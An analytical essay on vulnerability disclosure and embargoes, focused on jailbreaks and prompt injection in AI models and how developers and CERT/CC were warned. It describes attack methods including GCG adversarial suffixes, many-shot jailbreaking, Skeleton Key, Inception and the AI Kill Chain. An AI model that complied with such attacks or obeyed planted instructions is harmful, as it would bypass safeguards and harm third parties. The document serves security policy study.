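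### How embargoes fail

The simplest failure is that someone inside the embargo publishes early, often by accident. jericho's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* gives the example of Phoenix Technologies, which posted its advisory for a flaw called LogoFAIL eight days too soon in 2023 and then took it down. It also lists KRACK and says OpenBSD published without regard for other vendors, which is unfair because Vanhoef had allowed it. Clear terms and a firm date help with this kind of failure.

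A fix can also reveal the flaw even if everyone involved keeps quiet, as happened with Dirty Frag and partly with Spectre. Closed source code offers only limited protection, because researchers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed. The best defence is to release the fix everywhere at about the same time.

Finally, someone outside the embargo may find the flaw independently. jericho describes a 2009 Windows flaw that at least six researchers found on their own, and others may have found it and told nobody. Only a shorter embargo reduces this risk, however well vendors keep the secret.

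### How the risk grows with the number of parties

The formula for repeated attempts at an attack also works for leaks. If each of *n* parties independently leaks the secret with probability *p* before the common date, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, this comes to:

| Parties told | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10% |
| 50 | about 39% |
| 200 | about 87% |

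It isn't obvious what to count as a party. jericho estimates that a couple of dozen people at a single company might see one report, including managers, lawyers and executives. With 24 such people at each of fifteen companies, 360 people would see it. Even if each person had only a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them would leak is about 30%.

Some parties are also more likely than others to publish early. If ten vendors each have a 1% chance of doing so and an eleventh has a 50% chance, the overall risk is about 55%, and nearly all of it comes from the eleventh. Here, reaching an understanding with that vendor matters much more than shortening the list.

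Independence is the weaker assumption. In *regarding embargoes*, Unangst describes releasing patches too early for LibreSSL, a security library that shares code with OpenSSL. Unangst had seen OpenSSL's fixes for the secret flaws made public and concluded that the embargo was over. Because one early release caused the other, counting them as two separate leaks would overestimate *p*, and the formula would give too high a risk from telling more people. Parties can also fail together for a common reason, such as an intruder reading the mailing list they all use.

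In the Dirty Frag case, a shorter list of recipients would not have stopped SiCk, because the fix was public before the distributions heard about the flaw.

### How often people find the same flaw

Outsiders who find a flaw independently aren't among the *n* parties. Estimates of how often this happens differ considerably between two 2017 studies. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws and exploits, and estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android alone, the figure was 20% within 90 days.

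Part of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. RAND could detect a rediscovery only if someone made it public, and its collection came from people who had an interest in flaws that others would miss. The second study used records of duplicate reports in heavily examined software, where many people were looking in the same places, and like RAND's, it could not count attackers who kept their discoveries secret.

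The difference matters for an embargo. If *q* is the chance that an outsider finds the flaw in time, the chance that the secret gets out becomes 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, again assuming independence. RAND's yearly rate is about 1.5% over 90 days, so with ten parties at 1% each, the total risk is about 11%. With the Android figure of 20%, it is about 28%, and leaving out all ten parties would only reduce it to 20%. When rediscovery is common, excluding vendors gives up their help for a small gain in secrecy. An outsider may report the flaw privately, as ten researchers did with Spectre and Meltdown, so these totals are closer to the chance that someone else knows than to the chance of an attack.

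### The argument over AI tools

Both studies are older than the AI tools that now search code for flaws. On 28 April 2026, nine days before the Dirty Frag leak, Stanley (2026) posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to the public mailing list oss-security, asking whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found by these tools. Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find such a flaw again. Stanley also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw might be teaching the model about it.

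Bachmeyer (2026) agreed with the first point, arguing that a model that can find a bug for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Bachmeyer would treat every flaw found by a language model as already public. Bachmeyer would still let maintainers use a model on their own computers to write a fix, but would count sending the details to a cloud service as breaking the embargo, because attackers would have a strong reason to break into such a service.

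Dahlman (2026) replied that how easily others can find a flaw again depends on how much the first search cost. A flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer is easy to find again, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing may not be. Dahlman also thought that training was too slow to be the main worry, since training a large model takes much longer than the list's 14-day limit. Dahlman's main point was that publishing at once doesn't produce fixes faster. AI had made flaws easier to find without making secure code equally easy to write, and a stream of public emergencies would interrupt the people who had to write it.

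The next day, Stanley answered with a more practical case for openness. The projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but so many reports were coming in that trying to handle them all privately was causing accidental leaks. Developers were using public AI services on secret flaws anyway. Public reports would also let many more volunteers help. But colleagues had told Stanley that some business contracts forbid AI companies to learn from customers' prompts, that new data takes around six months to reach a model, and that AI searches are still slow and expensive. Stanley decided to keep embargoes but discourage unnecessary ones. In a later reply, Walton (2026) noted Anthropic's advice that models can also sort reports, remove duplicates and draft patches, and added that a project would need very thorough tests before relying on this.

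jericho, writing after Dirty Frag, went further and declared embargoes dead. The most striking evidence in the post is an experiment by the security company Aisle, which took flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models. All eight detected the main FreeBSD flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. But Aisle had already picked out the faulty code, as jericho admits, and much of the work in a real search is knowing where to look. Eight detections also mean less without knowing how often the same models raise the alarm over sound code. There is some evidence of people searching the same places, though. The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug* reports that Theori, the company that found Copy Fail with its own AI tools, had found other undisclosed flaws in the same area of the kernel.

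Bachmeyer's rule seems too strong, because a flaw that someone could rediscover is still less dangerous than one with a published exploit. Dirty Frag doesn't support the rule, since SiCk started from a public fix rather than a new search. Dahlman's distinction is more useful, but model prices fall quickly, and a search that was expensive in April may be cheap by the end of the year. This favours short embargoes, and Project Zero and Anthropic have since moved in that direction.

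### Whether prompt injections are easier to find again

This debate was about bugs in code. Prompt injections could be harder to rediscover in some ways. If the developer of a hosted model changes it to resist an attack, there is usually no public patch for someone like SiCk to read. An attack may also depend on details of one product, such as an unusual way for an assistant to send data out, which an outsider would have to find by experiment.

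In most other respects, AI flaws should be easier to rediscover. A code bug often depends on a specific mistake in one place, but many different wordings can exploit the same weakness in a model, so a searcher doesn't need to find the original text. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 working texts and a searcher has a 0.1% chance of finding each one. If the chances were independent, the searcher would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real chance would be lower because similar wordings tend to succeed or fail together.

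The searcher also doesn't need source code or much programming skill, and can try an idea on whichever model is easiest to reach. If the attack transfers, everyone testing any of the affected products is searching for the same flaw. Dahlman's point about cost still applies to attacks that take a lot of automated searching to find. If the attack is a simple trick in plain language, the developers should probably assume that someone else already has it. An embargo then makes more sense for product-specific details, such as the route data takes out, especially if the vendor can close that route within a few days.

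## Private warnings to AI developers in 2022 and 2023

On 3 May 2022, Jon Cefalu of the AI safety startup Preamble found that a user's text could make OpenAI's language model GPT-3 ignore a developer's instructions, and he reported this to OpenAI the same day. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on 19 May.

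The attack became public in September. *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) described it on the 5th. The data researcher Riley Goodside demonstrated it on Twitter on the 11th, and the next day *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named it "prompt injection". Preamble made its report to OpenAI public on the 22nd. Cefalu explained in a comment under *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (Schneier, 2022) that the attack had been in the news all month and people had started to use it.

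Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Goodside with ending the secrecy, although Preamble's paper came out six days earlier. It isn't clear whether Goodside had seen that paper, so the rediscovery may not have been independent.

### What four months of secrecy achieved

OpenAI had about four months before the paper appeared. Under the customary 90-day deadline, Preamble could have published on 1 August.

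The extra time did not produce a fix. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that GPT-3's flaw had no quick, easy fix, so it was still there when other people found it. Willison hoped OpenAI could let developers send instructions and data separately, as databases do. But one version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for the two, and an instruction hidden in the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought truly separating them was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models.

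Secrecy may still have prevented some attacks. On 15 September, four days after Goodside's tweets, Twitter users took over a GPT-3 bot that the jobs site Remoteli.io ran to answer tweets about remote work. They made it repeat nonsense and threaten the president. Hundreds of people joined in and the bot soon shut down, as Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022) reported. But the harm was mostly embarrassment. Willison told Ars Technica that an injection probably didn't matter if only the person using the tool saw its output. Few products in 2022 gave a model access to anything valuable, so secrecy had less to protect than it would today.

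The delay hurt developers who were already building products on GPT-3, which OpenAI sold access to. Willison had been experimenting with prompts that turned questions into database queries, where an injected instruction could do more damage than an embarrassing tweet. He wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he wanted to be confident he could secure such software before committing to release it. Developers who heard about the flaw in May could have dropped a risky feature or kept the model away from private data, instead of potentially building on a false assumption for four more months.

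OpenAI could have warned these developers without telling the public. It required approval for products that used GPT-3, so it could find out who was building them. Under Manion's scheme for Spectre and Meltdown, the developers would have been downstream vendors, who learn of a flaw after the maker of the faulty component. A warning to so many companies would probably have leaked, and the idea behind the attack is simple enough that even a vague description might have revealed it. But the attack could do little damage at the time, so the risk of a leak seems worth taking.

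Publication also let outsiders test possible defences. Goodside proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks inside a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way around it. Others suggested asking a model to check for injections, but Marco Buono wrote an example that worked on the checker too. These failures were useful to developers who might otherwise have relied on the same ideas. During the private period, only OpenAI and Preamble could have made these discoveries.

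But a public warning would not have reached everyone. According to Willison, the company behind the Remoteli.io bot released it on 15 September, days after the attack became public.

Other developers' models may also have had the problem. Branch and colleagues tried 40 injections on three smaller models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and reported success rates of 42.5% for the first and 67.5% for each of the others. These models fill in a missing word from the words around it, so a changed answer may show only that a nearby word influenced the model. That is weaker evidence than GPT-3 obeying a new instruction. Still, a report to OpenAI could not protect people using another developer's model, and all three of these were already available to download.

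### How an attack on open models reached closed ones

GPT-3's users found prompt injections by hand. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) showed how to generate jailbreaks automatically by searching for a suffix, which is text that an attacker adds to a forbidden request so that the model answers it.

The researchers developed their suffixes on open-weight models because anyone with a model's files can calculate how each token affects the reply. Their program started with arbitrary text, repeatedly replaced tokens, and kept the changes that made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Replies that began this way usually went on to give the forbidden answer.

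In mathematical terms, the program looked for a suffix *s* that made this sum as small as possible:

Σₘ Σₓ −log pₘ(yₓ | x, s)

Here *x* is a forbidden request, *yₓ* is an opening that agrees to it, and *pₘ* is the probability that model *m* produces that opening given *x* and *s*. Each term shrinks as agreement becomes more likely. Adding up the terms for 25 requests favoured a suffix that worked on many requests, which made the jailbreak universal, and doing so across several models made the suffix more likely to transfer to others. The researchers used two Vicuna models and, for one suffix, two Guanaco models as well.

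They then tried the finished suffixes on closed models, whose files they did not have, using 388 new requests:

| Model and developer | Request alone | With the suffix from all four open models | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
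| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as successful if at least one suffix worked. The PaLM 2 figures are not quite comparable with the rest because the researchers generated eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any reply complied. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are now of historical interest.

### Why the attack transferred

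The high rate for GPT-3.5 can be explained by how Vicuna was trained. Its makers used replies from ChatGPT, so Vicuna was in some sense a copy of the model behind that product. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this explanation by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4, to see whether attacks developed on the copies would work better on the originals.

Copying cannot explain everything, since the suffixes also worked on PaLM 2 and Claude 1. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, suspected that the cause was similar training data, much of it from the same websites, according to a WIRED article reposted in Mesazona's *Defy All Defenses* (2023). Solar-Lezama added that the later training, in which people rate a model's replies, might not change its behaviour much. A related theory from research on image recognition is that different models can learn the same patterns, which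 are useful for their task but easy to disturb, so an attack that disturbs them in one model also works on another.

One experiment fits the idea that an attack transfers by exploiting what models have in common. As the program refined a suffix, the suffix worked better on closed models for the first half of the run and then worse, even though it kept improving slightly against the open models. The later changes probably exploited features of the open models that the closed ones lacked.

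Attacks transfer to some models more often than to others, but a low rate does not make it safe to leave a developer unwarned. Claude 2 resisted nearly all the automatic attacks, but the researchers got a harmful reply by playing a word game with it before using a suffix. They also suspected that a filter in Anthropic's chat product had blocked some attempts. That filter did not cover the service other companies used to build on Claude, so those companies may have been more exposed than the chatbot's users.

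### A few days' notice

Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The paper came out on a Thursday, and Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had heard about the attack earlier that week. Those three companies therefore had at most a few days' notice. Most companies that used their models presumably learned of the attack from the news.

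The researchers gave several reasons for publishing. Their method was easy to implement and resembled earlier work, so any dedicated team could have discovered it. People were already sharing handmade jailbreaks, so one more would do little extra harm. They also expected the danger to grow as developers let models act on their own, and wanted people to understand it before then.

These are good reasons to publish the result, but weaker reasons to release the code that generates the suffixes, as the researchers also did. A dedicated team could have written its own program, but the code also helped people who would never have made the effort. According to Metz, the researchers held back some of their suffixes to limit misuse. That would stop someone from copying those strings, but anyone who could run the code could make others.

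A much longer embargo would probably not have produced a complete fix, because researchers had not found one for similar attacks on image recognition after nearly a decade of work. A few more weeks might still have helped developers build better filters and tell the companies using their models which protections they needed to add themselves.

### Blocking a string and removing a cause

Zou and colleagues expected the examples in their paper to stop working soon. One of the published strings still worked on ChatGPT when Willison tried it for a post titled *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. By the time of the WIRED article, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the published attacks. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, then sent WIRED some new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said, "We have thousands of these."

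A filter can easily recognise a suffix that its makers have already seen, but the model remains just as susceptible to such suffixes. The attacker's program can start from different text and find a new one that the filter doesn't recognise. A finder who retests only the original suffix would wrongly conclude that the developer had fixed the flaw.

A more ambitious repair is to generate many attacks, train the model to refuse them, and repeat this with the improved model. This is the most effective known way to protect image recognition systems, but it usually makes them less accurate and protects them mainly against the kinds of attack their developers anticipated. Zou and colleagues did not know whether it would work better for language models. They wrote on their website that it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the behaviour.

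Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, drew a different lesson in the WIRED article. Narayanan assumed that people would misuse language models whatever the developers did, and wanted more effort to go into protecting likely targets, such as social networks facing AI-written disinformation. This approach would also mean warning more people about a flaw, since a social network can prepare for attacks that use a chatbot even though it can't repair the chatbot itself.

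### Warnings between rival companies in 2024

AI companies also find flaws in each other's models. In April 2024, *Many-shot jailbreaking* described an attack that worked on Anthropic's own models and those of other companies. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, then adds a real question at the end. Anthropic tested up to 256 such conversations and found that harmful replies became more likely as the number grew. The attack had become practical because some models could by then process about a million tokens at once, up from around 4,000 at the start of 2023.

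Anthropic told other developers and some academic researchers about the attack in confidence before it published. It wanted more people to work on a solution, and thought others would soon discover such a simple attack if they hadn't already. It also argued that it was better to deal with the problem before more capable models arrived, since current ones did not yet pose catastrophic risks. That last argument would be harder to make now, after the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026 over an alleged jailbreak.

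Removing the cause of many-shot jailbreaking would have made models less useful. The attack seems to rely on a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which is also what makes long prompts useful. Anthropic found that adding examples improved performance on harmless tasks in much the same way as it strengthened the attack. Training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of example conversations an attacker had to include. A shorter limit on prompts would have stopped the attack entirely, but would also have prevented many legitimate uses. Anthropic had more success with a method that checked and altered prompts before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. An attacker who can keep trying may still get through.

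Microsoft dealt similarly with a jailbreak it called Skeleton Key. The attacker persuades a model to add a rule to its guidelines so that it answers any request, putting a warning before harmful material instead of refusing. In tests during April and May 2024, the technique worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* states that the company told the affected developers before publication. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) covered the announcement in June, so the developers had a couple of months' notice at most, and perhaps much less. Microsoft had also warned other developers about an earlier jailbreak called Crescendo.

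Microsoft was unusually well placed to respond to the attack because it hosted other companies' models on its Azure cloud service and could add a filter there without waiting for their developers. It also updated its own Copilot assistants and added the attack to PyRIT, its tool for testing AI systems, so that customers could check their own products. Its public advice covered filtering prompts and replies, writing clearer system prompts, and monitoring for repeated abuse.

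The post listed the seven models that had failed Microsoft's tests but not which of them their developers had since protected. Whether a model was protected could also depend on how a product used it. GPT-4, which was not among the seven, resisted the attack in an ordinary message but not in the system prompt. Most products don't let users change the system prompt, but someone with direct access to the model can.

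These warnings reached more developers than Preamble's report did and led to publication sooner, but the finder still chose whom to warn. Microsoft's list presumably depended on which models it had tested, so a small developer with a similar model might have heard nothing until the announcement. FreeBSD was in a similar position before Meltdown was announced, except that a developer who missed the private warning about Skeleton Key could still use the published advice immediately.

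According to Futurism, computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found in tests that a well-known jailbreak still worked on many leading models more than seven months after it was discovered.

### Universal jailbreaks in 2026

Developers now use more safeguards than they did in 2024, but skilled testers still get past them. On 30 April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew forbidden help with cyberattacks from the model for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step agentic tasks.

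OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. The public learned about a serious jailbreak and OpenAI's response to it, but had no independent confirmation that it had been fixed.

Six hours is a short time for experts, but an ordinary user might not be able to do the same. Dahlman's argument about the cost of finding bugs implies that a developer should expect other skilled people to find something similar. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argued that existing reporting systems were not designed for a flaw that could affect every company building on a model. But the institute's result concerned only GPT-5.5, so whether to warn OpenAI's rivals as well would depend on testing their models.

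In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Gleave also leads FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that has found universal jailbreaks in models from all the leading developers. The essay mentions another universal jailbreak, of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, again for help with cyberattacks.

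Fifteen known techniques, for example, can be combined into 105 pairs. Only some pairs would work, but a developer who blocks them one at a time, as companies did with the strings in 2023, could need a long time to finish. Keeping one combination secret also achieves little if people can make another from the same public techniques. The results differed between the four models, which suggests that some developers had much better defences than others. However, a failed search does not prove that a model has no universal jailbreaks.

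Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that developers can usually act quickly, because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Both views may be correct, since a filter can catch many variants of an attack long before anyone knows how to stop the model itself from responding to them. In that case, developers need to share enough examples for their rivals to recognise the whole class of attacks.

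AI developers can now share warnings about flaws under a formal information-sharing agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, arranged it among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Confidentiality terms in some bug bounties may still stop someone who finds a flaw from telling a second developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement regularly and to publish how much they share.

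## CERT/CC's 2025 notice on two jailbreaks that worked across eight services

Anthropic and Microsoft chose which rivals to warn about the jailbreaks they had found. In March 2025, CERT/CC, which the chip makers had left out of the Spectre and Meltdown embargo, took on the job of warning vendors about two jailbreaks that worked on competing companies' services. It published its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), on 25 April as VU#667211.

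The researcher David Kuszmar reported the first jailbreak and named it Inception. In it, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then sets a second scenario inside the first where the usual restrictions don't apply. CERT/CC listed eight services where it worked: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Jacob Liddle reported the second jailbreak, in which the user asks the model how it should not answer a request and then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. CERT/CC listed the same services for this one, except Meta AI.

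Each jailbreak worked across the services with almost the same wording, and CERT/CC concluded that the services shared a weakness. This is better evidence of a shared flaw than Brave's tests of Tabstack and Cotypist, which used a different text for each product. But CERT/CC gave no success rates, so the jailbreaks may have worked nearly every time on some services and only occasionally on others. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the number of affected services made an attack more likely. An attacker could use them to get help with phishing emails, malware or weapons while hiding behind a legitimate service.

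### How the reports reached CERT/CC

Kuszmar had worked with CERT/CC on an earlier jailbreak, Time Bandit, which confuses ChatGPT about the historical period under discussion. SC Media, citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that Kuszmar found it in November 2024 and turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI had referred Kuszmar to Bugcrowd, a website for reporting flaws, and that US authorities had not helped.

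CERT/CC receives reports through a private website called VINCE. Finders can submit reports there themselves, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes a newer tool, FLARE-AI, that can also send reports to CERT/CC. If CERT/CC accepts a report, it tries to contact the vendor and asks them to log in, read the report and decide whether it is accurate. It works with vendors that reply to develop and test a patch if one is necessary, and helps notify companies further down the supply chain.

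CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, half the customary 90, whether or not a fix exists. It may choose another date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or a fix would require changing a standard. A vendor therefore can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring CERT/CC's messages. CERT/CC followed the 45-day schedule for the Time Bandit jailbreak, notifying OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and publishing on 30 January 2025.

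### One publication date, three lengths of notice

The two jailbreaks of April 2025 were harder to schedule, because CERT/CC did not notify all the vendors at once.

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | no entry | unknown |

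CERT/CC did not explain the later dates. It may have learned only in April that the jailbreaks worked on Grok, or had trouble finding the right person at X. Giving X 45 days would have moved publication to 23 May and given the first five vendors 78 days. Keeping the April date seems reasonable for attacks this simple, since other people could easily have found them in the meantime. X runs Grok on its own computers, so 17 days may have been enough to add a filter, though probably not to retrain the model. If CERT/CC learned about Grok late, it could have avoided the problem by testing all the major services before sending the first notification.

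CERT/CC listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks but published no entry for Microsoft, so it is unclear whether anyone warned the company. The omission may be an editing mistake, since both lists of affected services show Copilot as a sub-item of Claude, a competing product. If Copilot used a model from one of the notified developers, that developer's changes might have protected it too, but Microsoft would still have needed to check its own safeguards.

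The entries also include none of the many smaller companies that build products on these models. Manion would have told these downstream vendors before the public, but most presumably learned of the jailbreaks from the notice or the news.

### DeepSeek's answer

CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But it published only one statement, which DeepSeek sent on 27 March, three weeks after being notified. In the table, CERT/CC listed the other six vendors' status as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks and said it had received no statement from them.

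DeepSeek's statement addressed an example in which its model seemed to reveal "internal parameters" and its system prompt. The company concluded that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the report a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

The table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception and "Unknown" for the second jailbreak, even though CERT/CC named it among the affected services for both. DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked. The entries probably conflict because DeepSeek and CERT/CC define a vulnerability differently. CERT/CC's definition covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. A jailbreak fits if a developer's rules about forbidden content are a security policy. DeepSeek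 seems to have meant something narrower, such as a data leak or a faulty design. Vendors often exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure policies, so coordinators can expect this disagreement again.

DeepSeek was in the best position to check the supposed leak, and may well have been right about it. But most readers would take "Not Affected" to mean that the attack doesn't work, and DeepSeek's explanation doesn't support that.

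The problem is worse in the version of the notice meant for security software. CERT/CC supports only two statuses in this file, affected and not affected, so the file omits every vendor whose status is "Unknown". Only DeepSeek remains, listed as not affected, even though the entry's title names it among the vulnerable services. A program that read only the status field would find no affected products.

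Press coverage also differed from CERT/CC's lists. The Hacker News (2025) named every service except DeepSeek, although it isn't clear whether the table was the reason. It also didn't say which services each jailbreak affected, so readers could not tell that CERT/CC had listed Meta AI only for Inception.

### What the Time Bandit notice did better

CERT/CC's earlier notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), suggests why so many statements were missing in April. CERT/CC quoted an OpenAI spokesperson in the text but recorded in the table that it had received no statement from OpenAI. The table apparently omits replies that arrive by another route. Several of the "Unknown" vendors may therefore have answered CERT/CC about the April jailbreaks and changed their services, as CERT/CC wrote, but the public can't tell which ones did.

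OpenAI's statement was not very informative either. CERT/CC wrote that the company had mitigated Time Bandit, but the spokesperson only thanked the finder and said that OpenAI was "constantly working" to make its models safer. CERT/CC did not describe what OpenAI had changed or report any test of the mitigation, and it added neither when it revised the record on 27 July 2026.

In other respects, the Time Bandit notice was more useful. CERT/CC named a specific model, ChatGPT-4o, and reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. In these tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt and flagged it as a violation of the usage policies, but answered it anyway. One safeguard had apparently detected the attack but did not stop the reply, which gave OpenAI a specific fault to look for. CERT/CC also found that one form of the attack worked without an account, while another, which used ChatGPT's search function,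 required the user to log in. BleepingComputer also reproduced the jailbreak.

CERT/CC reported no such tests of its own in April. Testing two jailbreaks on eight services takes much more work than testing one on ChatGPT, and a coordinator may not have the staff for it. But independent tests matter most when services share a flaw, because each vendor can check only its own service and has little reason to publish a bad result.

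### What readers could do with the April notice

Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude could do very little about the jailbreaks. CERT/CC gave them no advice, and a jailbreak mainly endangers other people, such as those who receive phishing emails written with its help. The public did learn from the notice that safeguards from competing companies could fail in the same way, which none of those companies had much reason to announce.

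A company with a product built on one of these models had more at stake, but it would have to guess whether its product was affected, because CERT/CC listed chatbots and their owners and not the models behind them. The idea behind each jailbreak is simple, so the company could write tests from CERT/CC's general description, although an attacker could do the same. If no test produced a forbidden answer, the company would not know whether the developer had fixed the flaw or the tests were badly written.

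The company would also have trouble tracking the jailbreaks, because CERT/CC recorded no CVE identifier for them. CERT/CC gave no numerical severity score either.

Dates could partly replace the version numbers that hosted models usually lack. For each service, a coordinator could publish when it tested the jailbreak, how many attempts succeeded, when the vendor made a change, and what happened in a retest. It could share the exact prompts only with product vendors who need them for their own tests.

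If a coordinator tries a jailbreak 100 times after a repair and every attempt fails, it could honestly publish "no successes in 100 attempts on this date", but not "fixed". The true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since an attack with that rate fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Product vendors would also need to know where the developer made the change. A developer could stop Inception in its own chatbot by adding a filter there, as Anthropic may have done with some of the 2023 suffixes, but this would leave every other product built on its model exposed. CERT/CC's sentence about altered services would be true whether the developer changed the model or only its own chatbot.

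### CERT/CC's later AI notices

CERT/CC doesn't issue a notice for every jailbreak that affects several services. In the same article, The Hacker News described three other recent attacks on leading AI systems, including one that disguises instructions as a policy file. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* has no notice about any of them from mid-January to early July 2025.

Most of CERT/CC's later AI notices concern conventional flaws in individual programs, and such flaws fit the usual notice format well. For example, SGLang, a program for running language models, was the subject of at least five notices between March and July 2026. One from March concerns unsafe handling of data files, which can let an attacker run code.

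CERT/CC's lists for most of the period from July 2025 to 1 October 2026 include only one other notice about similar AI behaviour in products from several companies. The notice, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), describes a Retell AI service that uses OpenAI's models and lets customers create human-sounding telephone agents. Kriplani argued that Retell AI placed too few restrictions on these agents, so an attacker with little skill could use them for large-scale phishing calls.

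CERT/CC notified Retell AI on 29 August 2025 and four other companies (Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi AI) on 23 and 24 September. It published the notice on 24 November, so the companies had between 61 and 87 days' warning. None of the five had provided a statement, and the notice's table lists them all as "Unknown". Kriplani described only Retell AI's service, so it is unclear what CERT/CC had found in the other four companies' products. OpenAI is not in the table, perhaps because CERT/CC thought the missing restrictions were Retell AI's responsibility.

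Even without a fix or a reply, Kriplani could advise people to avoid giving sensitive information to AI voice agents. Kriplani could also advise developers to limit what their agents can do and have a person approve high-risk or high-volume tasks. CERT/CC could have included similar advice in April, such as telling product vendors to check their models' replies with their own filter and watch for users who keep rewording a refused request.

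## Publishing flaws that vendors had not fixed: the Month of AI Bugs and the Grok leak

In August 2025, three months after CERT/CC's notice on the two jailbreaks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger started publishing about one flaw in an AI product a day, in a series he called the Month of AI Bugs. *Wrap Up*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists 28 posts about products from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and a final demonstration of a self-spreading AI virus. Most of the products were coding agents, which read a project's files, write code and run commands.

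Rehberger normally reported a flaw privately first. If the vendor didn't fix it, he published it, partly to hold unresponsive companies to account, as he explained in *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025).

### From injected text to a tool call

Most of the attacks followed a pattern that Rehberger calls the AI Kill Chain in Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*. The agent first reads text that an attacker has planted, such as a comment in source code. It then becomes a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own legitimate access for someone who has none. Finally, it calls a tool without a person's approval.

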